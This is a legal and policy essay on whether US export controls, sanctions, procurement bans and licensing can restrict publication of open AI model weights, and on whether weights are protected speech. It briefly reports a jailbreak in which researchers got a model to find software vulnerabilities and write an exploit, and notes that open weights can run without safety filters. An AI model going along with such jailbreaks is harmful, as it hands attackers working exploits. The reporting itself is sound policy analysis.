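In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991. Copies soon spread abroad, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. His company later printed the source code of a new version as a set of books, because the export rules did not cover printed matter. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) still contained a note exempting printed encryption source code.

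President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce's control in 1996. In January 2000, after a federal appeals court had treated source code as speech, Commerce let people post encryption source code online if they sent the government a copy or its web address, and they didn't have to wait for a reply. Commerce still treats putting encryption software online as an export unless the publisher takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfers abroad. But publicly available source code falls outside the regulations if its publisher meets any notice requirement. Since 2021, only non-standard encryption has required notice.

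A rule for weights similar to the encryption rule would require only one email from the publisher and would give officials a list of new models. It would not let them stop a dangerous release, because the publisher could send the email and post the file at the same time. To stop a release, officials would need a waiting period, which the encryption rule never had.

The encryption rule exempts compiled code from export controls only if the corresponding source code is public. A similar condition for weights could exclude most open-weight developers from the exemption, because they keep their training data and training code private.

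### The 2025 rule on closed weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration added model weights to the Commerce Control List as entry 4E091. The entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about sixteen times the 6.3 × 10²⁴ that A used. The "E" means that Commerce classed weights as technology, a category for information, rather than as software, which is marked "D" and includes encryption programs.

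The rule exempted published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that this left most open AI development outside the controls. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since controlling them would have achieved little when anyone could download a better one. Each new open model that surpassed the previous best would therefore have extended the exemption to more powerful closed models.

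The rule had almost no practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the entry as still unenforced a year later.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was only for selected organisations working on cyber defence. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States.

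According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government was worried about a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had got Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from a family whose weights Moonshot publishes. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if it is correct, foreigners whom the order barred from Fable could still get this ability from other models.

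Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and promised the government more early access to its models. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

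Reddie points out that the weights never left the country during the episode and that people still dispute whether access to a hosted model is an export. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, described the order as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence. He told Congress that such letters don't require the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected to making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

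Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, overstate the effect of such a ban on American AI companies. They argue that it shuts most engineers out of their own companies' models because up to 70 per cent of technical staff are foreign-born, but many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rule doesn't cover. Having to remove even a fifth of its engineers from a project overnight could still do a company serious harm.

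### After the weights are public

Lutnick's letter worked in the narrow sense that it stopped all use of the models, because Anthropic controlled access to them. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls need physical chokepoints, where officials can count and track goods. A company's servers can act as a chokepoint, but controlling them doesn't help once other people have the model weights.

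If Commerce sends A the same letter a month after A publishes its weights, A can take down its own page, but C's copy stays online and D can keep selling access to customers in any country. The exclusion for published software covers the file D uses. But if D fine-tunes the model and keeps the result private, the regulations apply to the new weights because they are unpublished. E's surveillance involves no export, since E is an American investigator using an American service.

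A letter sent before publication is more likely to work, because the exclusion doesn't yet apply. Commerce could, for example, require a licence to send the file to a partner in Singapore. It is less clear that Commerce could stop publication, since publishing the file takes it outside the regulations. To do so reliably, it would probably need an exception like the one for encryption, which treats posting software online as an export.

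Just Security warns that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check users' identities, and would do little about domestic misuse. This objection is strong against a rule covering every open model but weaker against one limited to a few exceptionally dangerous models, because the purpose of that rule would be to end open access to them.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The most obvious one is the supply of chips for training. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a November 2026 rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo, and requires licences for five more countries. *Commerce Rule Closes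 Loophole China Was Exploiting* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) presents the rule as a way to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The rule could slow the training of these companies' next models but can't affect weights they have already released.

### What the Entity List stops

The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. In November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six others because it saw a risk that they would divert advanced chips to forbidden users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send these companies anything subject to the regulations, and that officials will presume against granting one.

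If Commerce listed DeepSeek, American companies would need licences to sell it chips, private software or unpublished technical help. DeepSeek could still download published software, which isn't subject to the regulations. After Commerce listed Huawei in 2019, Google stopped supplying its own apps, including the Play Store, for new Huawei phones, but Huawei could keep using the open-source part of Android.

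Listing DeepSeek wouldn't stop Americans from using its models either. The list restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they receive from it. DeepSeek could still publish weights, and a hospital in Ohio could still download them.

Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai and the GLM models, has been on the list since January 2025. In June 2026 it released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the committee on China, cites an American developer's finding that a later Zhipu model, the company's newest with open weights, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The American company that made Mythos Preview had considered it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The listing may have made Zhipu's models less capable by limiting its access to chips, but it did not stop the company from publishing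 a powerful one.

Commerce has been reluctant to list more Chinese AI developers. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a committee of several government departments approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but the Trump administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. By July 2026, Commerce had added nobody to the list since the previous October, the longest gap since 2008. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that Commerce still hadn't listed Chinese open-weight developers for allegedly distilling American models. When Commerce added to the list in November, it did not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot.

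### The dispute over open weights

In summer 2026 those claims led some officials to suggest restricting Chinese open models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions. Nvidia and Microsoft both have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run them.

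MacCarthy agrees that a general ban would be "a terrible idea", but thinks the campaign went too far, because open models should still face the risk assessments he proposes.

Anthropic also opposes a blanket ban but wants mandatory testing before release. In a June essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported tests like those the Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines, with government power to block unsafe models. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this a reversal of Anthropic's long-standing position. Opposing a blanket ban is consistent with supporting mandatory tests, because a ban would apply to any model with public weights, whereas tests would restrict models based on what they can do.

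In practice, a test could become a ban on the strongest open models. Anthropic satisfied the government by adding a filter that runs on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on such a filter, because users can run the weights without it. To pass the same test, the developer might have to train a model that is worse at finding software flaws, even for people who fix them. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so this rule would burden open-weight competitors more than Anthropic.

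A stricter test for open weights may still be justified, because nobody can withdraw them after a mistake. Its effect would depend on who has to take it. American law could require it of companies that operate in the American market, but not of a company in Beijing that never enters that market. The government would then have to stop American companies from hosting the untested model, which would raise the difficulties that MacCarthy acknowledges.

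Some people object to open weights for economic reasons. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, calls them "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in more advanced models. He also expects that if open weights dominate, the state will end up providing AI as public infrastructure. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes both claims and argues for a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools can spread widely. It also calls for an end to export controls that don't achieve their aims.

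Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls help China by making American companies look unreliable. They point out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order to Anthropic, and that Chinese models' share of use among the top models on OpenRouter rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent in 2026. But training a model of that size takes much longer than a day, so the order can have affected only when and how Z.ai advertised it. Most of the growth on OpenRouter came before the order, and low prices are a simpler explanation.

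Experience with other technologies also supports their argument. William Reinsch ran the Commerce Department's export controls when it relaxed the encryption rules. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the Washington think tank CSIS, he lists encryption, satellites and night-vision equipment among the products where strict American controls encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives. He also thinks that loose controls let dangerous technology reach China and Russia, and sees no clearly better choice than developing new technology faster.

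China has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. It used export controls in a similar way in 2020, when it restricted exports of the kind of recommendation technology TikTok uses while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell the app. Beijing couldn't recall Qwen or GLM files from foreign computers, but it could order Alibaba and Zhipu not to publish the next versions. It therefore has more power than Washington over the future supply of Chinese open weights. An American company that builds on these models could lose access to later versions.

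### Sanctions on software that nobody owns

Bessent's threat raises a different legal problem from export control. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. In August 2022, Treasury used the act to sanction Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixed users' cryptocurrency to hide its origin. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money.

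Six users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Treasury* (2024) the Fifth Circuit ruled that Treasury could not sanction the programs at the centre of Tornado Cash. These were "immutable" smart contracts, which run automatically on the blockchain. After their developers permanently gave up the ability to change them, in a procedure involving more than a thousand volunteers, nobody could alter or remove them or stop anyone from using them. The court held that something nobody can own or control isn't property under the Act. It acknowledged the problem of criminal use but left it to Congress to update the law. Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025.

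Published weights resemble the Tornado Cash programs in some ways. If nobody holds copyright in a developer's weights, the developer has no right to exclude people who downloaded them from another source. The developer also can't change or withdraw those copies. Sanctions that named only a published weight file could therefore face the same objection as the sanctions on Tornado Cash.

The copies themselves resemble Tornado Cash's programs less closely, because nobody could switch off those programs while Ethereum kept running, whereas D can delete its copy of A's model at any time. D also controls who uses the server. A court could easily order D to stop, even if nobody owned the numbers in the file. Anyone with a copy can also alter it, as B and C did.

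Treasury could sanction a developer instead of its weights. *Van Loon* doesn't prevent that, because a company has bank accounts, contracts and other ordinary property. Sanctions on Moonshot would stop an American hosting company from paying it under the Kimi K3 licence. They would have much less effect on someone using a free model under the MIT licence, who owes the developer nothing. Treasury would therefore have more to block when a licence preserves more of the developer's rights.

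The emergency powers law also restricts the president's power over "informational materials", such as books, films and artworks. A company using a sanctioned developer's free weights could argue that the weights are exempt as informational materials. Treasury could reply that a file that writes working cyberattacks is a tool rather than informational material. The case for exemption would be easier to make for a published paper describing the model.

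*Van Loon* is less of a problem for export control, because the export regulations cover software and technology whether or not anyone owns them. Published weights are not covered because Commerce has chosen to exclude published material, and it could narrow that exclusion.

### Procurement bans and the position in December 2026

By early December 2026 the United States had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models, but the federal government had restricted its own use of some. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Such a ban avoids most of the legal problems with licences, sanctions and export control, because the government is deciding what to run on its own computers.

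The House report of 20 November argues that the problem extends well beyond government. Its examples of companies using Chinese models are Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner, Anysphere (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The report compares these models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. Its recommendations include building American alternatives and finding out which models companies are running. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

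The comparison with Huawei overlooks that models are harder to identify than telecoms equipment, as the House report acknowledges. An engineer can find a radio on a mast, but people can rename a model, alter it and build it into another product. Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, so an agency buying the tool would not have known that it contained a Chinese model. Even a ban on one named developer can be hard to apply. DeepSeek made some of its smaller models by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and an agency could reasonably wonder whether a model with American weights and Chinese training counts as DeepSeek technology.

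## Whether publishing weights is protected speech

The federal ban on DeepSeek applies only to the government's own computers. If Congress required A to get permission before publishing its weights, A could challenge the law under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction but doesn't bind private companies. Hugging Face can therefore remove C's file without raising a First Amendment question. The government may already be close to requiring permission. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that President Trump's June 2026 executive order on advanced models is voluntary in name but "a de facto licensing regime".

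A court would first decide whether the First Amendment covers the publication of weights. If it doesn't, the law needs only a rational basis, which almost any safety rule has. If it does, the standard depends mainly on what the government is trying to restrict. A law aimed at ideas faces strict scrutiny, so the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive option would serve it. A law aimed at something else, such as the volume of a loudspeaker, faces intermediate scrutiny. Such a law survives if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burdens speech no more than necessary.

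Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block publication instead of punishing it afterwards, but they sometimes allow them. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

### Bernstein, Junger and Corley

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get permission to publish it, and the State Department refused permission for both the program and his academic paper about it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit ruled for him. The court reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and that people write source code partly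 for other people to read. It expressed no opinion on compiled code.

The ruling has no legal force, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Other courts still cite it. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) objects that Silicon Valley has shortened the ruling to "code is speech", when the court held only that something can be speech even though it is code.

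Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Martin of the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code and told the trial court to apply intermediate scrutiny.

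*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) was the appeal in *Reimerdes*, the case about the program that defeated DVD encryption. Eric Corley had posted the program's source code and compiled code. The Second Circuit held that a programmer's commands to a computer are never speech, but that what a program conveys to its user sometimes is. It presumed that code one programmer shares with another is speech covered by the First Amendment, even in compiled form. It still upheld the order barring Corley from posting the program or knowingly linking to it, because the law applied to the program for its ability to unlock DVDs, which isn't speech.

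### Files for printing guns

In 2013 Cody Wilson made the first 3D-printed gun and put the files online. Blackman (2020) recalls in *The Right to Code and Share Arms* that the State Department ordered Wilson to take them down. Blackman later represented Wilson's company, Defense Distributed, which sued the department and settled in 2018. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), New Jersey's attorney general then sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. The state also made it a crime to give anyone but a licensed gun manufacturer digital instructions that "may be used" to program a 3D printer to make a gun.

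On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled for New Jersey in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Krause (2026) wrote that the First Amendment can cover code but doesn't cover "purely functional code", and that whoever seeks protection must show that the code expresses something. A court should consider the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code conveys, if anything. Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score because a score has no purely functional use. She preferred to compare code to navigation charts, which courts treat as products even though they convey information.

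The court never decided whether the gun files are speech. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint didn't explain what the files contained or how people used them, and the company had turned down a chance to add those details.

The company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Josh C reports in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* that the petition raises both the status of code and the dispute over where the case should be heard. Defense Distributed's *Application for Extension* (2026) argues that the ruling conflicts with those of other appeals courts. It does conflict with *Junger*, which protected all source code because people can use it to exchange ideas, but less so with *Corley*, which also considered who was communicating with whom. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey first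 declined to respond, then filed its opposition on 25 November after the Court requested a response. The justices have not yet decided whether to take the case.

### Are weights like code?

The case for protecting weights has three premises: code can be speech, weights are like code, and publishing them communicates something. The Abundance Institute told the Commerce Department in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the department's power to restrict the publication of open models. An essay in Lawfare goes further and treats language models as "pure speech", so a law restricting them would face strict scrutiny.

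The first premise is safe, since even Krause accepts it. Rozenshtein attacks the second by putting a short program beside a list of weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the program, while an expert can learn nothing by reading the weights. Numbers can communicate, of course. If a model predicts exam marks with the formula

mark = 40 + 5 × hours of study,

a reader can see at once that a student who does no work should expect 40 and that each hour adds five. But A's model has 70 billion weights, and no person chose any of them.

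A could answer that few people read compiled code either, yet *Corley* covered it. Rozenshtein overlooks this part of *Corley* in writing that courts have avoided treating compiled code as protected. Still, the compiled code in *Corley* came from source code that a programmer wrote, and A has no equivalent text.

A might do better to rely on its own choices. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that developers exercise editorial control when they select training data, set a model's objectives and design its guardrails. He cites *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about its feed as expression. Barthold is defending models' outputs, but the same choices also shape the weights. The law professor Peter Salib replies that developers build systems like ChatGPT to say almost anything, including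 ideas that neither the developer nor the user has thought of or endorsed. His point is convincing for a general assistant such as A's model, but less so for a model that a campaign group has trained to argue for vegetarianism, because the group chose the message.

The weakness of the third premise is that people mostly download weights to run them. Rozenshtein borrows an example from Orin Kerr, another law professor. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't turn selling padlocks into speech. Nearly any object conveys information about itself, so that can't be enough to make distributing it speech.

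Some researchers download weights to study them. They compare a model before and after fine-tuning, look for the part of it that produces refusals, and publish altered weights so that others can check the result. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) lists slower research on AI safety and security among the drawbacks of restricting weights. Rozenshtein accepts that scientific data may be protected but argues that weights are still mainly used to run a model.

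This reply is less decisive under Krause's test, because the result depends on the particular use that a law burdens. A university that publishes a small model's weights with a paper, so that others can repeat the experiment, could have a good claim, while a company that releases the same file to attract customers could have a poor one. That difference is a problem for regulators, because anyone can run the university's copy. A legislature could let approved researchers exchange weights privately, which would protect much of the research but not open publication.

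### The right to receive information

The First Amendment also protects the right to receive speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold relies on this right, which matters most for Chinese models because DeepSeek, as a foreign company operating abroad, has no First Amendment rights, but its American users do.

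Rozenshtein concedes that a restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model, just as the government couldn't ban a video game by calling it compiled code. But he points out that most people use models through hosted services and don't need the weights. Hosted services are enough for someone who would be equally happy with ChatGPT, but not for a lawyer whose clients' papers can't leave the office or someone who wants a model that no company hosts.

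The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* denies that a model's answers are any human's speech, but doesn't claim that the First Amendment is irrelevant to weights. Salib would give AI systems the weaker protection that tools for speech, such as loudspeakers, receive. A court that agreed would probably uphold a narrow safety rule but might strike down a broad or arbitrary one.

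### Speech without an owner

A's copyright and speech claims are both weaker because nobody chose the individual numbers in the file and the file mainly performs a function. But the tests differ, so A could win on one claim and lose on the other. Copyright requires a human author, whereas people can have a right to publish or read material that has none. The telephone listings in *Feist* had no copyright, yet a law against printing them would still raise a First Amendment question. Conversely, Apple owned the copyright in its compiled operating system, but a court using Krause's test might find the same file purely functional and so unprotected as speech.

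A speech claim can also conflict with a developer's defence in a copyright case. If a company argued that its weights deserve the same protection as books because they are a compressed library of human writing, songwriters could quote that against it in a copyright suit. If it wins on the ground that its weights store no copies, as Stability AI did, it loses one of its better reasons for calling them speech.

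### A licence with speech safeguards

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech. He proposes that any system for licensing weights include First Amendment protections either way.

Courts have defined these protections in cases about film censors and permits. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court held that a censor must either approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time. The censor must prove that the law doesn't protect the film, and the court must decide quickly. Other cases require narrow and definite criteria, so that an official can't refuse a licence out of dislike for the applicant. The *Bernstein* court found that the encryption rules lacked these safeguards. Officials had vague criteria and no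 firm deadline, and Bernstein couldn't ask a judge to review their decision.

The Constitution might not require all of these safeguards for weights. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system for park events needed only adequate standards and access to a court, because it did not consider what anyone planned to say. A licence based on a model's capabilities could be similar. Congress could still add the stricter safeguards so that the system would not be struck down if a court later decided that weights are speech.

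The safeguards would be useful even if it didn't. Londono (2026) warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, which puts protected expression at risk. The Commerce Department's private letter to Anthropic in June is an example.

Short deadlines carry a risk that film censors didn't face, since a censor who missed one only let the public see a bad film. If an agency misses its deadline and A may then publish automatically, nobody can recall the weights. Congress could reduce this risk by sending unfinished cases to a judge instead of allowing publication by default.

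### A ban, a testing duty and a removal duty

Suppose Congress banned the release of any model that can write working attacks on hospital equipment. The government could rely on *Corley*, because the ban concerns what the weights do, and on Krause's opinion that the words "may be used" in New Jersey's law are clear enough. But that law covers a few kinds of file with one function. A ban on weights that "may be used" to attack computers would include most strong programming models, and a court could well find that it burdened far more speech than necessary. Congress could instead define the ban by a model's score on a published test, and let A challenge the result in court. If officials banned a Chinese model because of its answers about Taiwan, the ban would face strict scrutiny and probably be struck down. A law against E's covert surveillance would avoid most of these problems, since it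 would restrict E's conduct rather than A's publishing.

A duty to test model weights before publishing them is easier to defend if the publisher may release them as soon as it has run the listed tests and filed the results. No official can then refuse permission, and the main burden is delay. If an agency must approve the results, the duty becomes a licensing requirement and needs criteria for approval, a deadline for the decision and court review.

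A duty to publish the results raises the separate question of when the government can make a company speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) treats California as an early test case because xAI has challenged the state's training-data disclosure law. Courts generally accept compelled statements of plain fact more readily than compelled opinions, so a company would have a weaker objection to reporting that its model completed 12 of 100 test attacks than to describing the model as dangerous.

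Any legal duty on hosts must allow for what they can know about the files they host. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know the contents, because shops would then sell only books that somebody had inspected. A similar law for models would push Hugging Face to host only those that somebody had inspected. California's hosting rule avoids this problem by applying only to hosts that act "knowingly", though a host may still delete a doubtful file to be safe.

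Officials might also pressure Hugging Face directly rather than use the law. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional. On Techdirt's *1st amendment* page, Mike Masnick explains that officials may persuade, but not coerce, an intermediary to remove something.

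A removal duty would be safest if a judge first ruled on the particular file and C had a chance to object, but others could copy the file before the ruling. *Freedman* allows a brief restraint to preserve the status quo until a court rules. A statute could similarly make the host suspend downloads for a few days, then restore the file unless the government obtained an order.
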